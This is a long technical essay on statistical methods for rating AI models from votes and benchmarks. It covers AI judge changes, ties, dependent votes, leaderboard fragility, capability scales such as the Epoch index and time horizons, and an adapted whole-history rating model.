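Replacing an AI judge midway through a record changes the whole panel at once. Suppose A leads B by 100 points under the old judge, and the new judge is twice as sensitive. The lead doubles to 200 points, and B's chance of winning falls from 36% to 24%. Without a term for the judge, WHR fits this as a change in the models, raising A by about 50 points and lowering B by about 50. The random-walk prior also spreads the change over time, so the curves begin to separate before the new judge starts.

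A new judge can differ from the old one in its overall strictness, in what it rewards and in how finely it distinguishes answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) separates these three changes and finds that they can occur independently. Greater strictness largely cancels in a comparison, because it affects both answers. The other two changes do not cancel, and a change in what the judge rewards can reverse the order of two models.

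Newer versions of a judge model do not change in a predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as graders of school essays. Strictness changed in all five pairs, and a measure of agreement between graders clearly changed in four. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models as judges and found no reliable gain from one release to the next. Stronger judges showed less position and length bias, but they still showed some.

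The judge's instructions can affect its ratings, as can its version. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a test for whether the evaluated system or its judge has changed. It creates one of its artificial changes by keeping the same judge and asking it to be stricter. An evaluation record should therefore include the judge's exact version, prompt and settings.

Some variation remains even when all of these are fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran fixed versions of Claude Sonnet repeatedly on the same evaluations. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the paper's measure of how often the leading model changed was 12% for Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for Sonnet 4.6. Averaging repeated judgments reduces this variation but does not remove a bias that appears every time.

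If the site has stored the old answers, a new AI judge can assess them all again, so that one judge covers the whole history. This is rarely possible with human voters. A cheaper option is to have both the old and new judges assess the same answers from several frozen models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends such a test before the new judge scores anything that matters. If the judges differ only in strictness, a correction is enough. If they rank the frozen models differently, the old answers need new scores. If the new judge can no longer tell the models apart, its scores should not be used.

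### Ties

Ties can distort the scale as random votes do. Ameli and colleagues found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons up to September 2024 were ties. If ties are equally common for every pair, counting each as half a win has the same effect on the ratings as replacing it with a coin flip. With 20.4% ties, a 100-point lead among the decided votes shrinks to 79 points.

The tie rate can change even if the models don't, for example if a site redesigns its voting buttons. The votes from Arena's converted chats contain no ties, because Arena discards the battles that users skip. Suppose these votes grow from 0% to 50% of the record, while 20.4% of the other votes are still ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the lead in the example rises from 79 points to 89.

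Dropping the ties would keep the lead at 100, but it would discard the information that voters found the answers equally good. One alternative is a model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967, in which judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If judges become more willing to declare ties, the threshold can rise while the ratings stay the same. To allow this in a long record, the model needs a separate threshold for each period.

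### Votes by the same person

Most Bradley-Terry fits treat votes as independent, which Fang and colleagues describe as a common assumption in statistical work on these models. But one person's votes are not independent, because the same tastes affect all of them. Someone who dislikes long answers will repeatedly vote against a wordy model. Fifty votes from this person contain less information about the public's preferences than one vote each from fifty people.

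If each person casts m votes and any two votes by the same person have correlation c, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. For 20 people casting 50 votes each with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Their 1,000 votes then carry as much information as about 290 independent votes, and the 95% margin on a rating is about 40 points instead of 22.

*OSCAR* simulated a similar problem, in which five AI judges assessed the same two answers to each prompt. When the verdicts were treated as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 83–84% of the time. Grouping the verdicts by prompt raised this to 94–95%. Asking one AI judge the same question many times has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated.

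An analyst who knows which votes came from the same person can group them in the same way. The Compar:IA data contain no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not test for dependence between votes by the same person. Ameli and colleagues model correlations between models that perform similarly, not between votes by the same judge.

Dependent votes affect WHR's rating curve as well as its error bars. If a group of like-minded visitors casts hundreds of votes in one week, WHR treats each vote as independent evidence, and the curve shifts toward the group's preferences. Giving less weight to each vote from a very active person would limit this effect.

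### How few votes decide the top rank

Even careful and independent votes may not settle which model is best. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that most influenced the order of the leading models. In one Chatbot Arena data set, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. Rankings from MT-Bench were much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully written prompts. Neither human-judged nor AI-judged rankings were consistently more sensitive to the removal of votes.

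The figure is so small mainly because the leading models were nearly tied. If a model has 2,000 votes in close contests, reversing one vote changes its rating by about a third of a point, so a one-point lead depends on about three votes, however many votes the site has collected for other models.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the analysis to adding votes, reversing votes and removing whole models. In seven data sets, including two from sports, small targeted changes could alter the top rank, the overall order and the margins of error. For most of the AI leaderboards, altering fewer than 1% of the votes was enough to change the top model. Removing an influential model could reorder much of the table. They also found that promoting or demoting a particular model took fewer votes than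 earlier research had suggested.

These are worst cases because the changes fall on the most influential votes. Random changes of the same size barely affected the overall order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which one model had to overtake another by more than their margins of error, and this took about 13 times as many changes on average. The range of ranks that Arena publishes for each model is therefore much harder to overturn than its single rank, although a deliberate campaign could still shift both.

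A single vote moves a WHR curve more than it moves a static fit, because each part of the curve depends mainly on votes from nearby dates. For a model with 100 votes a day and Coulom's drift, changing one vote moves that day's rating by about 0.37 points, compared with about 0.02 points in a static fit to a full year of the same votes.

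## What a rating point says about capability

A 100-point gap means odds of 1.78 to 1 that a voter prefers the higher-rated model, at every rating and on every date, if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the judges and prompts stay the same, and frozen model versions keep the scale fixed. Even then, the same gap may represent different amounts of capability at different points on the scale.

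Let c be a model's capability in whatever unit matters to the reader, such as bugs fixed per hour. The votes might follow

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(c_A) − f(c_B)))

where f is any function that rises with c. Every such f produces votes that fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. The ratings recover f(c), and the votes contain no information about how f(c) relates to c. Equal rating gaps mean equal capability gaps only if f is a straight line. (The uniqueness results for interval scales don't help, because they also concern f(c).)

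Equal gains in rating can correspond to unequal gains in capability. Suppose two programs, A and B, race to fix the same bug, and each program's chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long it has been working. A's chance of finishing first is then its speed divided by the sum of both speeds, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with speed as strength. A program that averages two fixes an hour is rated about 120 points above one that averages one, and a program that averages four is another 120 points higher, although the second step adds twice as many fixes an hour as the first. If ratings in this race rose by a steady 120 points a year, the number of fixes an hour would double every year.

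### Beating a rival and doing the work

In *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. Claims about pace, such as that progress is slowing, need an interval scale. They also depend on two links, one from the score to the thing measured and one from the thing measured to what people care about. Loose links are good enough for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but both links would have to be almost exact to show that the first person is 50% better.

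Games come close to meeting this standard, because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. Most work has no opponent, and a programmer has to make the code run whether or not somebody else's code runs better. If one model beats another on 99.9% of coding problems, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis points out that this doesn't make it 1,000 times better at coding.

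Even in chess, winning can be an imperfect measure of how good a player is. The best engines never lose to a human, so game results put no upper limit on their lead over humans. Lewis suggests that the engines owe this record more to never making a clear mistake than to brilliant moves, and doubts that avoiding mistakes should count for nearly everything.

The size of a rating gap also depends on how well the judge can tell competitors apart. Lewis imagines a job applicant, Alice, who is 10% more productive than another applicant, Bob. Suppose an employer's log-odds of choosing the better applicant rise in proportion to the difference in productivity. Suppose also that an expert employer chooses correctly 75% of the time when two applicants differ by 1%, while a poor judge needs a difference of 50% to do as well.

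| Employer | Chance of choosing Alice | Alice's lead over Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99.998% | 1,908 points |
| Poor judge | 55% | 38 points |

When the expert judges, a small advantage in quality is enough to win nearly every comparison. Changes in a judge's sensitivity can distort a rating curve, but even if each employer judged the same way for years and produced a consistent scale, a point on one scale would still mean about 50 times as much productivity as a point on the other.

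Conversely, a large difference in capability can produce a small difference in rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one writer's judgement, but suppose voters split evenly between the two models on 95% of requests and prefer Fable 95% of the time on the remaining 5%, the hard ones. Fable would then win 52% of all votes and lead by 16 points, although it would lead by about 510 on the hard requests alone.

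A separate rating for hard requests would reveal that difference if voters can see it. If two models each write a plausible proof and only one proof is correct, a voter who can't check them has to choose by something else, such as style.

### Questions as opponents

Tests with known answers remove the voter. In the Rasch model, which test designers use for exams, an AI model competes against a question. It wins by answering correctly:

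P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question as the second competitor. Scarff applied the same idea to climbing, with routes in place of questions. Two AI models never compete directly, but their abilities are comparable because both answer the same questions.

Suppose A has an ability of 2 and B has an ability of 1.

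| Difficulty of the question | A answers correctly | B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% |

If A is rated one unit, or 174 Elo points, above B, A's odds of a correct answer are 2.7 times B's on every question that fits the model, though A's advantage in percentage points varies by question.

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tests of vision, language and action. Each test case, such as an image, a question or a driving scenario, has its own rating on the chess scale. Models and people play only against test cases, and a Glicko-style formula updates both ratings after each result. All test cases share one slope, so a given rating lead means the same odds against any of them.

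When a task gives partial credit, the analyst has to choose a function that converts the task's own measure into a match score between 0 and 1, and that choice affects the rating gaps between models. If two models average 0.5 and 0.7 against the same test case, they are 147 points apart. If the function squares each average first, the gap is 184.

Sun and colleagues also want to measure how far a model is from mastering a task, which they define as reaching a required level of performance on the hardest test case. On their scale, a model needs a rating 382 points above that case's rating to succeed 90% of the time and 798 points above it to succeed 99% of the time, so the remaining distance depends heavily on the success rate required for mastery.

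These ratings still describe success on a particular set of questions. According to Lewis, a sound scale for answering maths questions does not yet measure mathematical ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for models in the middle of its range. Epoch AI gives the example of a very good model and an extremely good one, which both score 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

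score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The slope depends on how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability takes a model from 50% to 73%, which multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 2.7. On one with a slope of 3, it takes the model from 50% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by 20. The odds ratio for a given ECI gap therefore depends on the benchmark, unlike the ratio for a gap in the Rasch model or on a leaderboard of votes, which is fixed.

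One number also can't capture differences in specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

Epoch AI nevertheless describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

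Lewis replies that the assumed curve creates these intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% worth three. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). The steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal on the logistic curve, but on the straight line the second is about two-thirds as large as the first. In the full index, a model's scores on other benchmarks limit how much its position can change, but they don't remove the dependence on the curve.

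Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. Index values and plain ranks have a correlation of about 0.97, so a chart of the models looks much the same with either. But a correlation that high is little evidence about the pace of progress. The numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares also have a correlation of 0.97, although the last step between the squares, from 81 to 100, is more than six times the first, from 1 to 4. Ranks would also be a poor measure of progress because a company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would raise the top rank by a hundred places instead of one.

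A bigger problem, in Lewis's view, is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that separate the current leaders, so newer benchmarks may differ from older ones in slope as well as difficulty. The fit can distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

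The top score on the index rose 13 points in five months. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. The trend that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 converts to between 13 and 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the scale, so the rise from June to November was about twice as fast. Two dates are a weak basis for a trend, and Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so old scores can shift slightly. Even with perfect data, a doubled rate on the index would mean a doubled pace of capability gains only if a point represented the same gain at 170 as at 140.

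### Steady, speeding up or slowing down

Time horizons give a very different picture of the same period. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, then

log-odds of success = α(log h − log t)

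This closely resembles the Rasch model, except that the analyst measures difficulty directly, as the logarithm of human working time. The horizon itself is in hours, so it has a true zero and a familiar unit.

Suppose a company releases four models a year apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before, and each doubling adds one natural unit to the log-odds of success.

| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success on one-hour tasks |
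|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 73% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 88% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 95% |

Progress is speeding up when measured in hours, with gains of 1, 2 and 4. It is steady when measured in doublings and slowing when measured in success rates, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. All three columns describe the same results and put the models in the same order, because converting one column into another is a monotone (order-preserving) change of scale.

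Vote ratings have the same ambiguity. If a model series starts level with a frozen opponent and gains 100 points a year, its rating rises steadily while its yearly gains in win rate shrink. If the votes came from the bug-fixing race, the series would also work 1.78 times as fast each year as the year before, so its output would accelerate.

Lewis argues against treating capability as proportional to the time horizon, using two Claude models as an example. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. The increase is only 1.3 doublings, which sounds more like a version update.

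Lewis argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them, so a steady gain in ability produces an exponential rise in the horizon. The measured hours also depend on who is timed; METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks from METR's code. Hours may still be the right unit for someone who pays for labour by the hour. Lewis accepts that a model handling tasks twice as long could reasonably be called twice as productive, though he doubts that the horizon translates so simply into useful work.

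The choice of scale also changes how large past advances appear. In a version of the index that reaches back before 2023, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore 1.6 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis estimates that it is about 30 times as large when measured in time horizons. Many people had felt that the later jump was smaller. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable.

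Some claims hold on every scale that preserves the order of the ratings. If one company reaches a given level eight months after a rival, the lag is eight months whether the axis shows ratings, hours or ranks. An abrupt change of pace also still appears after any smooth change of scale, because the conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. However, a gradual speed-up on one scale can be steady progress on another.

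This matters for an apparent speed-up in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' yearly gain on the index rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. In METR's data, time horizons appear to have started doubling every four months instead of every seven sometime that year. If the change was abrupt, a smooth distortion of the scale cannot have produced it.

The apparent acceleration could come from a switch between two kinds of test. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, about when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. METR's test suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and models' scores begin to rise faster near the point where the short tasks end and the longer ones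 begin. Both measures could therefore contain the same artefact, in which case their agreement would not confirm the acceleration.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more finely, in which case the fit would estimate steeper slopes and still measure capability correctly. But the statistical case for the speed-up is not strong either, because Ho and colleagues' method detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

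### Calibrating points against outcomes

The log-odds of preference are a definite quantity even if they don't measure capability. A vote rating estimates how often users would prefer one model's answers to another's, which may be exactly what a company choosing a model for its chat app wants to know. An earlier Forum post, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, rejects most benchmark scores as measures of the pace of progress, but makes exceptions for Elo ratings, because their units come from the activity itself, and for time horizons, because they estimate a real-world quantity.

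Calibrating a rating, which means comparing it with an outcome that has its own unit, can also give it a wider meaning. Ho and colleagues calibrated their capability scale against time horizons. They randomly chose about 60% of the models with known horizons, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the other models. The line had an R² of 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median R² was 0.62.

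According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still held, the 13-point rise from June to November 2026 would mean a time horizon about six times as long. The conversion is useful for forecasting, but it only relates two sets of tests, which could share the distortions that Lewis describes.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. A record score therefore doesn't show that a model has reached a particular level of usefulness. Researchers have to find out separately which score corresponds to that level.

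Zilinskas and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between ratings from French votes and the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is evidence that voters tend to prefer more capable models, but it tests only the order of the models.

Testing the rating gaps would require measuring an outcome such as working time saved, bugs fixed or money earned. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because what people will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, though not necessarily how much more capable the model is. Suppose an employer tries three models rated 1300, 1400 and 1500, and they save the average worker 10, 20 and 25 minutes a day. Moving from 1300 to 1400 saves another 10 minutes, but moving from 1400 to 1500 saves only 5 more, so the ratings are not an interval scale for time saved. The employer can still use them to estimate that a new model rated 1450 would save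 between 20 and 25 minutes, as long as the votes behind its rating come from similar work.

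## Adapting and testing a whole-history model for AI comparisons

A version of WHR for AI models needs extra terms for prompts, judges and sudden updates, and it needs tests that could show it to be wrong.

No published study appears to have applied Coulom's daily rating curves to votes on language models, although a Python version of his algorithm exists and needs little more than two names, a winner and a day number for each game. Several studies have used related methods. As a check on timing, Bakshi and colleagues gave each Arena model a separate score for every week, with no prior linking the weeks. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) ran Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online Bradley-Terry method on arena votes, and all four pass information only forwards in time. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses Glicko and TrueSkill with optional drift between rounds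 of questions rather than between dates. The closest method is Polyrating, which adapts Coulom's prior directly.

### Polyrating

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, let a model's rating vary from one comparison to the next:

rating = base rating + shared bias terms + the model's own task terms

The bias terms describe the judges and are the same for every model. In the Arena votes, for example, the typical difference in length between two answers gave the longer one a 41-point advantage. The task terms measure how much better or worse a model does on particular kinds of prompts, such as those in Chinese. Normal priors keep both kinds of term near zero unless the votes support a larger value. Like WHR, the method estimates the most probable values given the priors and the votes.

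The priors allow related data to inform a fit. To measure the benefit, Dekoninck and colleagues varied the number of votes available and calculated the log loss on held-out votes. They then asked how many votes an ordinary fit would need to match Polyrating's loss at 10,000 votes.

| Ratings wanted | Borrowed information | Saving | Votes an ordinary fit would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | votes on other prompts | 77% | 43,000 |
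| Chinese prompts | votes on other prompts | 58% | 24,000 |
| Coding prompts | votes on other prompts | 38% | 16,000 |
| Human preference overall | benchmark results | 41% | 17,000 |
| Human preference overall | an AI judge's verdicts | 38% | 16,000 |
| Later versions of a model | votes on other models, including earlier versions | 38% | 16,000 |

The paper's headline saving for new models is 41%. The researchers used benchmarks by treating each question as a comparison, which a model wins if it answers correctly and its opponent does not. All these savings shrink as votes accumulate, because the priors matter less. Predicting held-back votes from the same data set is also easier than forecasting later ones.

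The last row of the table comes from the adaptation of Coulom's prior. Ratings stay constant between releases, and the change from one version to the next is a random draw from a normal distribution, however much time has passed. The prior covers only minor updates and excludes steps such as GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, after which the old rating is a poor guide to the new one.

Their results also show the danger of relying on a single anchor. When they fitted each task separately and fixed Mixtral 8x7B, Arena's reference model, at the same score, 97 of 114 models appeared better at Chinese prompts than overall. Mixtral is weak in Chinese, so fixing its rating raised most other models' ratings. In the joint fit, 67 models did better in Chinese than overall, and the only significant gains went to models from Chinese developers. The joint fit avoids the anchor problem by assuming that task terms are centred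 on zero, so it cannot detect a task on which every model does badly.

eth-sri's *Polyrating*, the code library for the method, can also let base ratings, task terms and bias terms drift between rating periods. With monthly periods and this option switched on, it comes close to WHR with extra terms. Its examples use one drift rate for all base ratings, however, so an analyst would still have to stop frozen versions from drifting.

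### The adapted model

Suppose judge k compares A and B on date t, on a prompt from category c. The adapted model is

log-odds that A wins = s_k × [r_A(t) + b_A,c − r_B(t) − b_B,c] + p_k × x

| Term | What it describes | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| r(t) | a model's rating on date t | constant for a frozen version, with a jump at each known update; slow drift only for a floating name |
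| b | how far a model's strength in one prompt category differs from its rating | averages zero over a fixed target mix of prompts |
| s | how strongly a judge's votes depend on quality | equals 1 for a reference judge |
| p | a judge's preference for the answer shown first | x is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does |

Suppose A is rated 100 points above B, but on coding A is 40 points weaker than usual and B is 20 points stronger. A's lead on coding is 40 points, which a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 reduces to 20. If this judge also favours the first answer by 30 points, A wins 57% of the time when shown first and 49% when shown second.

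As in WHR, the fit maximises the log-probability of the votes minus penalties for large jumps, fast drift and large prompt terms. The anchors, one of which sets the zero point, need votes in every period and, where possible, from every judge. The analyst can add terms for length or formatting in the same way as p. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that their objective is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best answer. That proof does not cover a model that multiplies ratings by unknown sensitivities, so the analyst should repeat the search from several starting points.

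The equation covers only votes with a winner. Arena's voters could also declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pairs of frozen models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month from January to August 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The stronger model's share of votes with a winner held steady at 66.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 119 points.

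Counting "both are bad" as half a win for each side would turn this into a false trend. If decided votes fall from 71% to 56%, roughly the change in those months, the apparent lead shrinks from 83 points to 65. The adapted model should therefore treat ties and "both are bad" as separate outcomes, with rates that can change over time. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved the online Bradley-Terry method's predictions by about 1%, while ignoring randomly chosen votes did not help.

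### Jumps on unknown dates

If a provider changes a model without announcing it, the date of the change has to be estimated from the votes. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) divide the record into periods with constant ratings and estimate where each period ends using dynamic programming, which builds the best division of a long record from the best divisions of shorter ones. The precision of the estimated dates depends on the size of the changes and the time between them. Their method allows all the ratings to change at once, but usually only one model on a leaderboard changes at a time, so separate jump terms for each name need fewer votes.

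A jump is harder to establish when its date is unknown. If it could have happened on any of 365 days, each day has a prior probability of 1/365, which lowers the log-probability by 5.9. With n votes on each side of the change, in close contests against well-measured opponents, a 100-point jump raises the log-likelihood by about 0.021n, so nearly 300 votes on each side outweigh that penalty. A 20-point jump needs about 7,100 votes on each side, roughly three times as many as when the date is known.

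### Terms that compete

Several terms can often explain the same votes.

| Pattern in the votes | Possible explanations | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| One model loses ground to the rest | a worse model, less favourable prompts, a change in judges' tastes | the same prompts and judge on both dates |
| All gaps shrink together | less sensitive judges, or prompts that separate models less | frozen versions of very different strength, compared on the same prompts |
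| A curve rises over several weeks | slow improvement, or one jump that the fit has smoothed | the date of any change at the endpoint |
| Ratings change when a new judge takes over | different models, or a different judge | both judges' verdicts on the same answers |

The most useful design is to rerun models on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed judge. Suppose a floating name, A, led a frozen version, B, by 100 points last year and leads it by 40 now. Suppose also that the analyst has stored last year's prompts and answers and can still run last year's AI judge.

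| A's answers | Prompts | Judge | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| last year's | last year's | last year's | 100 points |
| today's | last year's | last year's | 85 points |
| today's | today's | last year's | 60 points |
| today's | today's | today's | 40 points |

In this order, the change in A accounts for 15 of the 60 points, the prompts for 25 and the judge for 20. A different order could give a different split, for example if the new judge is especially strict about code. Only six of the eight combinations of old and new answers, prompts and judges are possible here, because nobody can run last year's A on today's prompts. The comparisons also need enough verdicts. With 10,000 independent verdicts in each row, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 5 points.

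*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits each judge separately, but ratings from separate fits can't be compared directly because each fit has its own zero point. A joint fit needs every judge to have compared some of the same models.

Chen and colleagues' data show that frozen models can be used to correct for a change in the judges. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. But few pairs on Arena lasted long enough to act as anchors over a year or more. Only 14 frozen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. To produce reliable curves, a site would have to deliberately keep old models in circulation.

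### Forecasting later votes

The most important test is whether the adapted model forecasts later votes better than a static fit with one entry per known version. The analyst fits both models only to votes cast up to a certain date, forecasts the following week's votes, and repeats this for later dates throughout the record. LMArena's Arena-Rank package can produce the static fit, and it lets an analyst prepare a data set once and fit many models to it.

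The improvement in log loss will be small even if the adapted model is right. When the odds are near even, correcting an error of e natural units in a rating gap lowers the log loss by about e²/8 per vote. For a 20-point error, the gain is 0.0017 per vote, and distinguishing it from chance takes about 4,600 test votes. The analyst should report log loss separately for votes on floating names, because the two models treat frozen versions alike.

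A model's total score can improve even if its rating curves don't help. Bakshi and colleagues added terms for related models to a Bradley-Terry fit and lowered the log loss on held-back votes by 0.00096. Terms that changed only the predicted number of ties lowered it by 0.00091 on their own. An analyst should therefore add drift, jumps, prompt terms and judge terms one at a time. If drift does not improve forecasts for floating names, the curves are not justified, however plausible they look.

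### Checking the gaps

Calibration tests whether the predicted rating gaps are the right size. The analyst groups forecasts by predicted gap and compares each group with its results. Favourites with a predicted lead of 200 points should win 76% of their decided votes. If they win only 70%, their real lead is 147 points. A single slope can summarise the errors. A slope of 1 means that the predicted log-odds are right on average, and a higher slope means that the forecasts are too close to even.

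For related Arena models, Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 1.09 on held-out votes. A correction lowered it to 1.04, but when they applied corrections from older data to newer models, some slopes fell to between 0.88 and 0.95. The calibration test therefore needs votes cast after those used in the fit. A slope clearly different from 1, or errors that grow with the rating gap, would count against reading the ratings as an interval scale. LMSYS's "sandwich" standard errors remain valid when the formula is wrong, but they only describe the uncertainty of the best-fitting ratings and don't correct the gaps between them.

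The triple test checks whether gaps add up, by comparing the direct gap between two models with the gap implied by their results against shared opponents. It uses only votes from the same week, so that slow changes in the models don't cause a mismatch. When Bakshi and colleagues ran the test on Arena's votes, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones for unrelated models, very close to the ratio of 1 that the formula predicts, but 1.28 times for versions of the same model. Different sizes of one model showed a similar effect. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes, a lead of 105 points, while their results against other models implied a lead of 73.

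This failure affects the jump terms directly, because a jump is the gap between two versions of one model. Bakshi and colleagues' joint fit gives a factor of 1.37, so a new version that gains 50 points against the field would appear to gain about 69 in direct votes against its predecessor. The analyst can estimate jumps from votes against unrelated models, or add a multiplier for related pairs.

Counting cycles is a weaker test. In *UNICBE*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found 81 cycles among 129 Arena models after removing pairs with fewer than 50 comparisons. With 50 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so some of these cycles probably arose by chance.

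### Duplicates and refits

A site could also list one frozen version under two names, without telling voters, and fit both as floating names. Apart from chance variation, the two ratings should agree and both curves should stay level. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of a model to Arena to study selective publication, but a test of rating curves would need many such pairs over several months.

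If each copy has 1,000 votes, the gap between them has a standard error of about 16 points, so 95% of gaps should be smaller than about 30. Among 20 pairs of duplicates, one larger gap would be normal. Five or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 trials, and would show that the error bars are too narrow. If both copies' curves moved together while the anchors stayed level, that would reveal a change in the prompts or judges that the other terms did not capture.

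The last test is to refit the model with different link functions and drift rates. Dekoninck and colleagues compared several formulas on Arena votes. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and Davidson's tie model predicted almost equally well, and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% was only slightly worse. Arena's votes therefore provide little evidence about the curve's exact shape, and any conclusion that depends on that shape is weak. A rating decline is also weakly supported if it disappears when the analyst halves the drift rate.

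### What splitting the votes costs

When two models are almost evenly matched, n direct votes between them estimate their rating gap with a standard error of 2/√n natural units, or about 347/√n points. The table applies this to 1,000 votes spread evenly over a year, with an independent rating gap estimated for each period.

| Period | Votes per period | Error of each gap | Error of a change between two periods |
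|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 1,000 | 11 points | – |
| Quarter | 250 | 22 points | 31 points |
| Month | 83 | 38 points | 54 points |
| Week | 19 | 79 points | 112 points |

Keeping the error at 11 points every month would take 12,000 votes. Without those extra votes, splitting each month's votes further among five prompt categories and three judges would leave five or six votes in each group, with an error of about 150 points.

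A random-walk prior recovers part of this loss by sharing votes between nearby dates. Suppose the 1,000 votes compare a floating name with well-measured opponents. With Coulom's drift, the standard error is about 20 points in the middle of the year. It rises to about 28 at the end, the date most readers care about, because there are no later votes to use.

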